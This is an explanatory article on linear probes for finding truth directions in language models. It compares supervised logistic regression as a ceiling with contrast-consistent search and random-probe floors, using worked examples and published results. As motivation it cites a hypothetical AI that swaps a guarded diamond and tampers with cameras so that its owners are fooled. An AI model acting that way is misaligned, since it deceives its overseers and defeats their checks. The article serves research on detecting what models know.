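# Supervised linear probes as the reference point for unsupervised truth-finding in language models

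## Two ways to find a truth direction

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a neural network's input from the network's internal numbers. In recent years, researchers have used probes to test whether a language model's internals contain information about the truth of a statement even when the model writes something false. Some train their probes on statements that people have labelled true or false. Others look for truth without labels, and usually report a labelled probe's score as a ceiling, the best score that a probe without labels could be expected to reach. The value of that comparison depends on what each kind of probe takes as input and what its training optimises.

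### Activations and probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It represents each token by a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vectors a little and mixes in information from other tokens. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's vectors. The vectors produced along the way are called activations. There is one for every token at every layer, so anyone probing a model must first choose which ones to read.

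Most studies take the vector at the last token, because in a model that reads from left to right only the last position can carry information about the whole text. The layer is chosen more by trial. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read the vector at the full stop ending each short factual statement, and used layer 15 for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on every layer and chose among the layers afterwards.

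Probing a model does not change it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Their networks classified images, but the same method works for text. The researcher records the activations, fits a linear classifier to predict the property of interest, and tests it on held-out examples. The researcher can then see whether a weighted sum of the activations at that point in the network is enough to pick out the property.

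The weights of a linear probe form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction in activation space. A truth direction is one along which true and false statements separate.

### Finding it with labels

The standard supervised probe is logistic regression. Write x for the activation vector of a statement, w for the weights and b for a single number, the bias. The probe computes a score

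w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid maps a score of 0 to 0.5, a large positive score to nearly 1 and a large negative score to nearly 0. With three entries instead of several thousand, x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3 give a score of 0.8, and hence a probability of about 0.69 that the statement is true.

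Training consists in choosing w and b so that these probabilities agree with the labels. Let y be 1 for a statement labelled true and 0 for one labelled false, and let p be the probe's probability. The cross-entropy loss for one statement is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss for a statement labelled true is 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training minimises the average loss over all examples plus an L2 penalty, λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a constant that the experimenter sets.

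The penalty matters more here than in many other uses of logistic regression because an activation vector may have more entries than there are labelled statements. In that case, some set of weights will usually fit any labelling, even a random one. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features can overfit, which would make its readings meaningless. Penalizing large weights reduces overfitting, and testing the probe on separate data shows how much remains. Because the loss is convex, it has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck, so two people with the same data and the same λ should arrive at the same probe.

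Mallen and colleagues fix the penalty at 10⁻³. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a weight decay of 0.1 as the penalty. It takes the last token's activation at one layer, subtracts the mean activation, and drops the bias so that the direction passes through the origin. It trains the probe for 1,000 steps on 70% of each dataset and tests it on the other 30%.

Difference-in-means is an even simpler supervised method that requires no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones and uses the result as w. Marks and Tegmark argue that this can come closer to the direction along which a model represents truth, because logistic regression may deviate from that direction to classify better.

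An invented case with two-entry activations shows how. Suppose truth adds 1 to the first entry and falsehood subtracts 1 from it. Suppose also that some unrelated property of the statement adds 2 to both entries or subtracts 2 from both. Two true statements then sit at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and two false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of the means is (2, 0), exactly the direction in which truth moves the activations. Yet as a classifier it fails on half of the cases: the true statement at (−1, −2) scores below zero and the false one at (1, 2) above it. Logistic regression moves towards the direction (1, −1), which cancels the unrelated property and sorts all four statements correctly, but which lies 45 degrees away from the direction of truth. So the probe that classifies best need not be the one that best describes the model. (Marks and Tegmark also give a version of difference-in-means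 that corrects for such interference by means of the covariance of the data. It coincides with linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s.)

### Why do without labels

People make mistakes when they label data, and Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, describe how human error affects language model training more generally. A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce common misconceptions, and a model trained to produce text that human raters like may produce errors that the raters don't notice. Burns, Ye and colleagues think larger models alone will probably not solve this, because the problem is the training objective rather than a lack of capability. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, raise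 the same concern and add that human feedback becomes less reliable as models move into more complex domains.

For some statements, nobody can supply a label. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system carries out plans too complicated for its owners to follow, and one of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The owners would still see a diamond in the footage and label it safe. But the part of the system that predicts the footage must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict what the camera will show.

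The remaining motive applies even when people label without error. A label records what people take to be true, whereas a researcher may want the model's latent belief, meaning what the model itself treats as true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) note in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is no ground truth for what a model knows, as distinct from what we think we know. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) say in *CCS-Lib*, which describes a software package for training both kinds of probe, that distinguishing a model's knowledge from its representation of human beliefs sometimes requires avoiding human labels altogether.

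These reasons to distrust labels do not yet show that a method without labels does better. Training without labels removes one way human opinion can influence the probe, but it does not guarantee that the probe finds what the model itself represents as true.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, which holds whether or not we know which one it is. CCS looks for a direction in activation space along which this property holds. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to have the property, which Farquhar and colleagues later disputed. The question "Are cats mammals?" will serve as an example of how the method works.

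The experimenter first writes out a question with each of its two answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts form a contrast pair. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, so a film review can be paired with "positive" and "negative". The model processes both texts, and the experimenter records the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth matters here, but the difference in wording may well be larger. CCS therefore computes the mean activation of all the texts that end in "Yes" and subtracts it from each of their activations, then does the same for the texts that end in "No".

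Suppose one entry of the activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and that truth adds 1 to it and falsehood subtracts 1. "Are cats mammals?" then gives 6 for the "Yes" text and −6 for the "No" text, while "Are cats reptiles?" gives 4 and −4. Most of each value comes from the final word. The mean is 5 for the "Yes" texts and −5 for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's mean leaves 1 and −1 for the mammal question and −1 and 1 for the reptile question, so the entry is now positive for true texts and negative for false ones.

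This works because the questions have mixed answers. If "Yes" were correct for every question in the set, the means would be 6 and −6, and the subtraction would wipe out truth together with the final word. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, something an experimenter can only do with the labels in hand. For questions that nobody can answer, as Canavan and colleagues point out, the balance is unknown. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations to a common size, which they consider less important than the subtraction.)

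The probe itself has the same form as logistic regression, σ(w·x + b), and differs only in how it arrives at w and b. Let p⁺ be its probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ its probability that the "No" text is true. Since exactly one of the texts is true, the two probabilities ought to sum to one, and the consistency loss measures by how much they fail to:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

On its own this would be useless, because a probe that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies it perfectly. Hence a confidence loss, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero:

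min(p⁺, p⁻)²

CCS adds the two and averages the sum over all contrast pairs. A few invented probabilities for the cat question show which cases the total distinguishes.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

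With the confidence loss added, assigning 0.5 to both texts gives a loss 25 times as high as a confident and consistent answer such as 0.9 and 0.1. Calling both texts true gives an even higher loss. The confidence loss isn't enough by itself either, because it is the same for 0.1 and 0.1, which calls both texts false, as for 0.9 and 0.1. Only the consistency loss rules out calling both false.

The formula has a small flaw because it favours probabilities that are slightly too low, for no reason related to truth. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2) sums to 1.1 and the pair (0.8, 0.1) sums to 0.9. Both miss one by the same amount, but the loss is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. Farquhar and colleagues noticed this bias and used a symmetrical version of the loss in their experiments.

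Unlike the loss in logistic regression, this loss is not convex, so the result of training may depend on where it starts. Reversing the direction w turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.1 and 0.9 without changing the loss. Halfway between the two directions, at w = 0, every probability is 0.5 and the loss is higher, which could not happen if the loss were convex. Burns and colleagues start from ten random directions and keep the run that ends with the lowest loss, which again requires no labels.

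CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, the trained probe's two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", one from each text of the pair. It takes the average because training brings the estimates close together without making them equal. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, and the answer is "Yes" because this exceeds 0.5.

Reading the answer as "Yes" assumes that the probe's "true" label means true. The first and last rows of the table have the same loss, although one labels "cats are mammals" true and the other labels it false. CCS sorts the questions into two groups but cannot determine which group has the answer "Yes". Resolving this sign ambiguity requires something outside the loss.

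In practice, researchers nearly always use labels to decide which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues compute the accuracy under both readings and report the higher one. Mallen and colleagues flip the probe if it ranks a labelled validation set worse than chance. Laurito and colleagues use Platt scaling, which learns a multiplier and an offset for the scores and so can reverse them. Burns and colleagues also describe a method that needs no labels, at least in principle. If "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so the sentence that joins them with "and" must be false. The group containing that sentence is the false one. This requires that the model can handle such compound sentences and that the probe also works on them.

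*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) derives its direction from the differences between matched true and false statements. The paper describes the direction as identified without labels up to its sign, which leaves one binary choice for the whole dataset, whereas logistic regression uses a label for every example. Calling the probe "unsupervised" is still slightly generous, because somebody had to check the sign against known answers.

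### The top principal component

Burns and colleagues also tried a method without the two losses. It uses the same contrast pairs and subtracts the means in the same way, then takes the difference between the two activations in each pair. In the invented example above, the mammal question gives 1 − (−1) = 2 and the reptile question gives −1 − 1 = −2. With real activations, each difference is a long vector, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, called the top principal component. The method splits the questions into two groups according to which side of zero their differences fall on along this direction, but the direction's sign is as ambiguous as before.

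The method assumes that truth is a salient feature, meaning a property that accounts for much of the variation in a set of activations. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical, so once the effect of "Yes" and "No" is removed, truth should be the main thing that still varies. But nothing in the calculation refers to truth or probability, so if another property varies more from pair to pair, the top component will follow that property instead.

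Variance also depends on the scale of the activations. If we multiply one direction of the activations by ten and have the next layer divide it by ten, the model's behavior doesn't change, but PCA may choose a different direction. Burns and colleagues therefore added a variant that looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, regardless of scale.

### Accuracy and AUROC

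Comparisons of these probes often report accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly at a chosen threshold, such as a probability of 0.5 or a score of zero. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking.

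If a probe gives two true statements scores of 2.1 and 0.4 and two false ones scores of 0.9 and −1.3, the true statement has the higher score in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy with a threshold at zero is also 75%. Adding 2 to every score makes the probe classify all four statements as true, which lowers accuracy to 50%, but the ranking doesn't change and the AUROC remains 0.75. Mallen and colleagues note that AUROC stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. That makes it convenient for probes such as difference-in-means, whose scores have no natural zero. Reversing the sign of the scores, however, changes the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.25.

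Both measures compare the probe with known answers. Canavan and colleagues evaluate every method, including the unsupervised ones, against the true labels of a held-out test set. They acknowledge that such labels would not exist for the tasks that motivate the research, which are beyond human ability.

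## The supervised probe as ceiling and the random probe as floor

A probe's score on the test labels, such as 71%, is hard to interpret without upper and lower reference points. For the upper reference, Burns and colleagues train a logistic regression probe on the same activations with the true answers, and they call it "the ceiling of all possible methods". The lower reference is harder to choose. It could be guessing, the model's own answers or a probe with random weights, and CCS looks much better against guessing than against the other two.

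### Why labels give a strong reference

The case for calling logistic regression a ceiling rests on the form of the two probes. CCS answers "Yes" when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5. That happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻ and, since the sigmoid preserves order, exactly when w·x⁺ + b is larger than w·x⁻ + b. Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts after the subtraction of the means. The bias cancels, which leaves the rule

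w·(x⁺ − x⁻) > 0

The answer depends only on the difference between the two activations. The top principal component and a probe with random weights use the same rule with different values of w.

For logistic regression, Burns and colleagues join the two activations into one vector, so the probe computes u·x⁺ + v·x⁻ + b, with a separate weight vector for each text. Setting u = w, v = −w and b = 0 reproduces the answers of a CCS probe with weights w. Logistic regression can therefore represent every classifier that CCS can, and many others. If both methods always found the best classifier available to them, CCS could do no better than logistic regression.

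Labels also make the best classifier easier to find. Logistic regression trains on the same kind of labels used to evaluate it, and its loss is convex, so the starting point doesn't affect the result. CCS has no labels and its loss is not convex, so its result can vary widely between starts. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. On Amazon product reviews, all the runs scored about 94%. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, they ranged from 49% to 90%.

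The CCS loss is also only loosely tied to accuracy. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4 cannot distinguish true texts from false ones, and its loss is 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.20. A 2023 replication of CCS found that the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on held-out questions, though their accuracy stayed high. They often rated both texts of a pair true, or both false, but they usually gave the right one the higher score, which is enough for the decision rule above to classify the pair correctly.

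### Six models and ten datasets

In 2022, Burns and colleagues made the comparison that later work builds on, using models that are small by today's standards. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which process a whole text at once; GPT-J, which processes text from left to right; and T5, UnifiedQA and T0, which have a separate encoder and decoder. The ten datasets cover review sentiment, news topics, entailment between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and physical common sense. They used 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), 60% for training and 40% for testing, and put each question in about nine different wordings. All the probes used the activations at the last token, by default from the last layer.

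The model's own zero-shot answers, given without worked examples, serve as a further baseline. Its answer is whichever of the two labels it assigns the higher probability. Since many models are biased towards one label regardless of the question, Burns and colleagues also shift the threshold until each label gets half of the answers. This calibration raises the average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, though it relies on knowing that the datasets are balanced.

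The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over datasets and wordings. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show how much of the distance CCS covers from a floor to the ceiling.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | Top principal component | CCS | Logistic regression | CCS, share of distance from 50% | CCS, share of distance from zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 41% | −14% |
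| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 79% | 22% |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 42% | 26% |
| T5 | 58.8 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 62% | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 81% | 18% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 63% | 24% |
| T0 | 90.5 | 65.3 | 77.6 | 90.5 | 68% | none to cover |

On average, CCS scores 21.2 points above guessing and the supervised probe scores 33.7 points above it, so CCS covers 63% of the distance. Measured from calibrated zero-shot, CCS covers 4.0 of 16.5 points, or 24%. The 63% describes how much of the linearly decodable information CCS recovers without labels, but the 24% matters more to someone who could simply ask the model. CCS does worse than RoBERTa's own answers, while for T5 it closes half the gap between the model's answers and the supervised probe.

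Burns and colleagues leave T0 out of the mean because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. T0's own answers are as accurate as the supervised probe's, so there is no gap between them for an unsupervised probe to close. The ceiling applies only to linear probes on these activations, and a model's own answers don't come from such a probe.

A change of floor can also move the share while CCS itself hardly moves. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd questions and answers in front of each prompt, in the hope of misleading the model. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% and logistic regression from 89.8% to 90.1%. The share of the distance from zero-shot that CCS covers thereby jumps from 18% to 67%, almost entirely because the floor sank. (Burns and colleagues saw similar effects when the added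 answers were correct, so the prefix may have confused the model without giving it a reason to answer falsely.)

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes that researchers report all probe scores as shares of the distance from floor to ceiling, and shows a case where the raw score misleads. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, a task for which the best possible predictions can be computed exactly. The probe's target was a quantity that the network needs for weighting the studies. On data of a different kind from the training data, the probe's R², the proportion of variation it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less to find. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's share rose from 78% to 82%. The drop in R² alone would have wrongly suggested that the network's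 representation had deteriorated.

Garg uses different reference points from Burns and colleagues. The ceiling is the best prediction possible from the whole input, and the floor is the best prediction possible from some simple part of it. For truth probes, such a floor would be the accuracy of a classifier given only the wording of the statements. This floor matters most when a supervised score is close to perfect.

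### Probes that learned nothing

Fifty per cent is the right floor for guessing, but it is too low for a probe whose sign the experimenter picks by looking at the test labels. Flipping the sign turns a probe with 40% accuracy into one with 60%.

If a probe has accuracy a before its sign is chosen, its accuracy afterwards is 0.5 + |a − 0.5|. Suppose the accuracies of random probes are normally distributed around 0.5 with standard deviation s. Their average distance from 0.5 is then √(2/π) × s, or about 0.8s, so the average accuracy after choosing the sign is about 0.5 + 0.8s.

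For a probe that guesses at random on each of 400 test questions, s is 0.5/√400 = 0.025, and the floor is 52%. If s is 0.2, the floor is 66%. A spread that large arises because a random direction in activation space is rarely exactly at right angles to truth. It is too large to come from luck with the test questions.

A simplified model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that truth pushes the difference x⁺ − x⁻ one way or the other along a single direction, and that everything else varying in these differences spreads evenly over several thousand directions. A random direction picks up a small part of the truth signal, but an equally small part of the rest. Its accuracy, once the sign is right, averages

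0.5 + arctan(r)/π

where r² is the variance due to truth divided by all the other variance. If truth accounts for half of the total, r is 1 and the average random probe is right 75% of the time. If truth accounts for a tenth, r is 1/3 and the figure is 60%. In both cases the best direction would classify almost perfectly. The score of an untrained probe is thus a rough gauge of how salient truth is, and the contrast pairs and the subtraction of the means have made it salient before any training begins.

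The 2023 replication measured random probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, which Burns and colleagues had not done. It gave CCS its usual random starting weights and did not train it. These probes scored well above 50% once the test labels had been used to set their sign. Trained CCS probes and supervised probes did better, but CCS did not beat the untrained probes by a huge margin. The replication included only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%. Truth is easy to decode on those datasets, so random probes should do unusually well there, and the floor is probably lower on harder datasets.

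Later studies also use this baseline. Farquhar and colleagues evaluate the untrained CCS probe alongside the others, and Canavan and colleagues draw random directions and give each the sign with the higher AUROC, as they do for CCS. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements that models make up, instead uses training labels to set the sign of its CCS probe. That removes one of the two advantages. A probe that guesses at random goes back to 50%, because a sign that happened to fit the training questions has even odds on new ones, but a random direction that correlates with truth keeps its gain. A random floor is therefore comparable with CCS only if both probes get their signs in the same way.

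### Twenty directions or one

If random directions do well, many different trained directions should do very well, and the replication found that they do. It trained CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, until it had 20. With UnifiedQA and all datasets combined, accuracy was 92% for the first direction and 91% for the second, and the average declined only slightly over all 20. This weakens the hope that a language model contains just a few truth-like directions, so that a little extra information would be enough to pick out the right one.

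However, the 20 directions are not separate records of the truth. Suppose that truth adds 1 to both entries of a two-entry activation and falsehood subtracts 1 from both. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and each separates true statements from false ones perfectly, but only because each partly coincides with (1, 1), the direction in which truth moves the activations. In thousands of dimensions, 20 directions can each partly coincide with a single truth direction in the same way.

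The replication tested this by removing the direction between the mean of the false activations and the mean of the true ones. It subtracted each activation's component along that direction and trained new probes on the result. In the small example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both become (0, 0). With real activations, the accuracy of both CCS and the supervised probe dropped to about 50%, which is chance. Removing the direction that CCS had found lowered accuracy by one point.

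For logistic regression, this outcome follows from algebra and would occur on any dataset, whether or not a neural network produced it. After the subtraction, true and false statements have the same mean activation, so any linear probe gives both groups the same mean score. Because the loss is convex, scores that vary around that mean can't produce a lower average loss than giving every statement the mean score. On the data used to compute the means, the probe therefore can't achieve a lower loss than it would by ignoring the activations and giving every statement the same probability. A linear probe can still be somewhat more accurate than this constant prediction, since a few extreme points can shift a mean while most of the others remain separable. The CCS loss isn't convex, so the argument doesn't cover it, and its failure had to be observed.

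Computing the difference of the means requires labels. The experiment helps us interpret the ceiling by showing where the information about those labels lies, but it doesn't show how an unsupervised method could find it.

### What the loss adds to the contrast pairs

The random floor is high, so it is unclear how much CCS's own loss contributes, and the table above gives a partial answer. The top principal component, which uses the same contrast pairs but neither of the two losses, averages 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. It covers 60% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling, compared with 63% for CCS. The variant that looks for two tight clusters averages 70.2%. For RoBERTa, the principal component beats CCS by 3.6 points. Burns and colleagues report that the standard error of their averages is at most about 0.8 points, so CCS's average lead of 1.1 points over the principal component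 looks modest.

Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from what it shares with PCA. Both methods use pairs of texts that differ in little but their truth, and both remove the effect of the final word. The idea that gave CCS its name, that the probabilities of opposites should sum to one, would then be secondary. Burns and colleagues instead take the same results as evidence that truth is a salient feature inside models and hence easy to find. Both readings can be true, but the first is a reason not to credit the model with salience that the experimenter built into the pairs.

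Schouten and Bloem tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on five datasets where CCS works well. With both terms, average accuracy is between 87% and 100%. With only the confidence term, it is still between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, it falls to between 60% and 70%, within the range that the simplified model above gives for random probes.

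Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve along a direction in which the activations barely vary. Every score there is close to zero and every probability close to 0.5, so the two probabilities of a pair sum to close to one whatever the question. The confidence term rewards large scores and so pushes the probe towards directions of high variance. On film reviews, probes trained with that term alone had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Schouten and Bloem conclude that what matters is consistency relative to the amount of variation. They turn this into an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no random starts. Its results match those of CCS almost exactly wherever CCS is stable.

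The near-tie between CCS and PCA nevertheless depends on where one reads the activations. In their main comparison, Burns and colleagues put the answer at the end of the text and read the last token. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer, PCA's top component matched or nearly matched CCS on most datasets. When they read them at the full stop after the answer, its performance dropped sharply on three of the nine datasets.

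| Dataset | CCS, median | Top component | Best of the first five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 92 | 56 | 94 (the fourth) |
| Cities and their countries | 98 | 51 | 97 (the second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 92 (the second) |

Truth was the second or fourth largest source of variation at that position, but CCS still found it. The CCS loss therefore adds about 40 points in these cases and almost nothing in others, so PCA is a useful lower reference for CCS but a poor substitute for it.

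### When the ceiling is too low or too high

The accuracy of a logistic regression probe is an upper bound on the accuracy of an unsupervised probe only if both use the same activations from the same layer, the supervised probe is close to the best available classifier, and the test questions resemble the training questions. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

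The supervised probe's fit is the hardest to check. An activation in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, so the joined pair has 8,192, while each dataset in the Burns and colleagues study offers only 600 training questions. Using several wordings of each question adds examples but no new questions. With so many weights, the result depends on the regularization penalty, and the paper doesn't report one for logistic regression. If the penalty was too weak, the probe overfitted the training questions, and 78.1% underestimates what a linear probe can achieve with labels. If the true figure were 85%, CCS's share of the supervised probe's gain over guessing would drop from 42% to 33%, with no change in CCS. Garg also notes that a ceiling set too low inflates this share. Training the supervised probe on growing numbers of labels would show whether its accuracy has levelled off.

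The ceiling can also be set too high. In some of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues report the accuracy of logistic regression on its own training data. This shows that some set of weights fits the labels, but it overestimates what a supervised probe would score on new questions, especially when there are more weights than training examples.

A supervised probe can score below an unsupervised one if the two are given different inputs. Many supervised probes use the final token of a single text, whereas CCS uses both texts of a pair. Suppose the topic of a question adds 3 or −3 to one entry of the activation, while truth adds 1 and falsehood adds −1. True texts then have the values 4 and −2, and false ones 2 and −4. Even with labels, no threshold classifies more than three of the four correctly. Subtracting the "No" text's value from the "Yes" text's cancels the topic and leaves 2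 where "Yes" is correct and −2 where "No" is correct. An unsupervised probe on the pairs would reach 100%, above the supposed ceiling of 75%. Canavan and colleagues avoid this by scoring all their probes, including the supervised one, on the difference between the two activations.

The choice of layer poses a similar problem. For T5 and UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues got better results from CCS in the middle of the network than at the end, so a supervised probe's score on the last layer is not a ceiling for CCS on a middle layer. Canavan and colleagues use the same layer for every probe, but they choose the one where CCS does best on unmodified grade-school maths problems. This favours CCS, since a supervised probe might do better on another layer.

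Picking the best layer by test accuracy also inflates the result through luck. If 32 layers were equally good and each measured accuracy had an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the best layer would appear about 5 points better than it is. The gain is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers are similar, but a random probe is a fair floor only if its layer is chosen the same way.

When the test questions differ from the training questions, the supervised score measures how well the probe transfers, and an unsupervised probe trained on unlabelled examples of the new kind may beat it. A supervised probe also can't learn what separates two groups if all its training examples come from one of them. In one experiment, Canavan and colleagues train only on safe computer commands and test on a mixture of safe and malicious ones. They have to choose the supervised probe's sign with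 test labels, as they do for a random probe, so it's hard to see it as a ceiling.

### CCS in studies from 2025 and 2026

CCS looks weaker in recent work on newer models and harder tasks than it did in 2022. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares it with internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. CCS reaches 67.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, while the newer method reaches 77.0%. The figures are 63.0% and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 53.0% and 68.0% on Alpaca, where the task is to judge replies to instructions. CCS scores lower on all three even though its figures are the best over all layers and both signs. Given the usual gain from choosing the sign, its 53.0% on Alpaca is hardly distinguishable from the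 accuracy of a random probe.

These numbers show that it's possible to do better than CCS without labels, but not how much a linear probe trained with labels would have recovered from the same activations. On TruthfulQA, the missing 28 points could mean that CCS chose a poor direction, or that no single direction at any layer would have been good enough.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a supervised reference for label-free measures simpler than CCS. It tests whether properties such as the length of the activation vector, or its distance from neighbouring activations, can separate correct from incorrect answers. In GPT-2, Mistral-7B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, these measures reach an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.62, while the best supervised probes reach between 0.76 and 0.89. In Mistral-7B, the best label-free measure closes 31% of the gap between guessing and the supervised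 probe. The models and data differ too much from those of Burns and colleagues for a direct comparison, but none of these measures uses contrast pairs, and their weak results are consistent with the suspicion that most of CCS's performance comes from the pairs.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models, but has no supervised probe as a ceiling. In models with at least two billion parameters, CCS separates harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy in 52.4% of layers and at least 75% accuracy in 28%. In the smaller models, it reaches these thresholds in 19% and 1.6% of layers. The difference between large and small models is informative without any reference point. The 62.5% threshold is less informative, because random probes with a free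 choice of sign average that accuracy in the simplified model above when the property in question accounts for only 15% of the variance.

Sadiekh and colleagues include a different control, replacing the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This replacement substantially changes their measures of whether a probe treats opposite statements consistently, so the probes respond to more than the shape of the sentence. But this control can't measure how much of the difference between harmful and safe statements CCS has missed.

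Schouten and Bloem's results show why the supervised score is useful even when it is an imperfect ceiling. On RTE, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, the median CCS probe scores 50% at the answer token and 57% at the full stop. Without a supervised probe on the same activations, we cannot tell whether Llama-2-7b fails to represent the answer at that layer or CCS fails to find it.

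## When the information is there but the unsupervised method misses it

If CCS scores 50% on a task, training a supervised probe on the same activations can help show why. If the supervised probe also scores about 50%, the activations may not contain the answer in a form a linear probe can read. If it scores 90%, the answer was readable, but CCS found a different feature. Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison in experiments where CCS and similar methods picked out the most prominent feature in the activations, even when it was only a random word at the end of the prompt. However, a supervised probe's result can also mislead, whether the score is low or high.

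### What each verdict leaves open

A supervised linear probe can fail even when the activations contain all the information needed for the right answer. Suppose each text is a film review followed by the word "positive" or "negative". One entry of the activation is 1 if the review is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable, and a second entry is 1 if the final word is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". The text is true when the two entries agree, so true texts sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These points are the corners of a square, with true texts at one diagonal pair and false texts at the other, so no straight line can classify more than three of the four correctly. A later layer could still compute the answer from the two entries. A probe may also fail because the layer was badly chosen or there were too few labels.

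Success is more informative, but what it shows depends on the supervised probe's input. Farquhar and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, give logistic regression both activations of a pair, whereas CCS uses only their difference. In the film example, the first entry is the same in both texts of a pair, so logistic regression can ignore the final word and use that entry to tell whether the review is favourable. The entry cancels in the difference, so CCS cannot use it, whatever its weights. The supervised probe can therefore reach 100% accuracy where even the best CCS probe would fail. A comparison meant to show that CCS chose the wrong direction should give the supervised probe only the difference, as Canavan and colleagues do.

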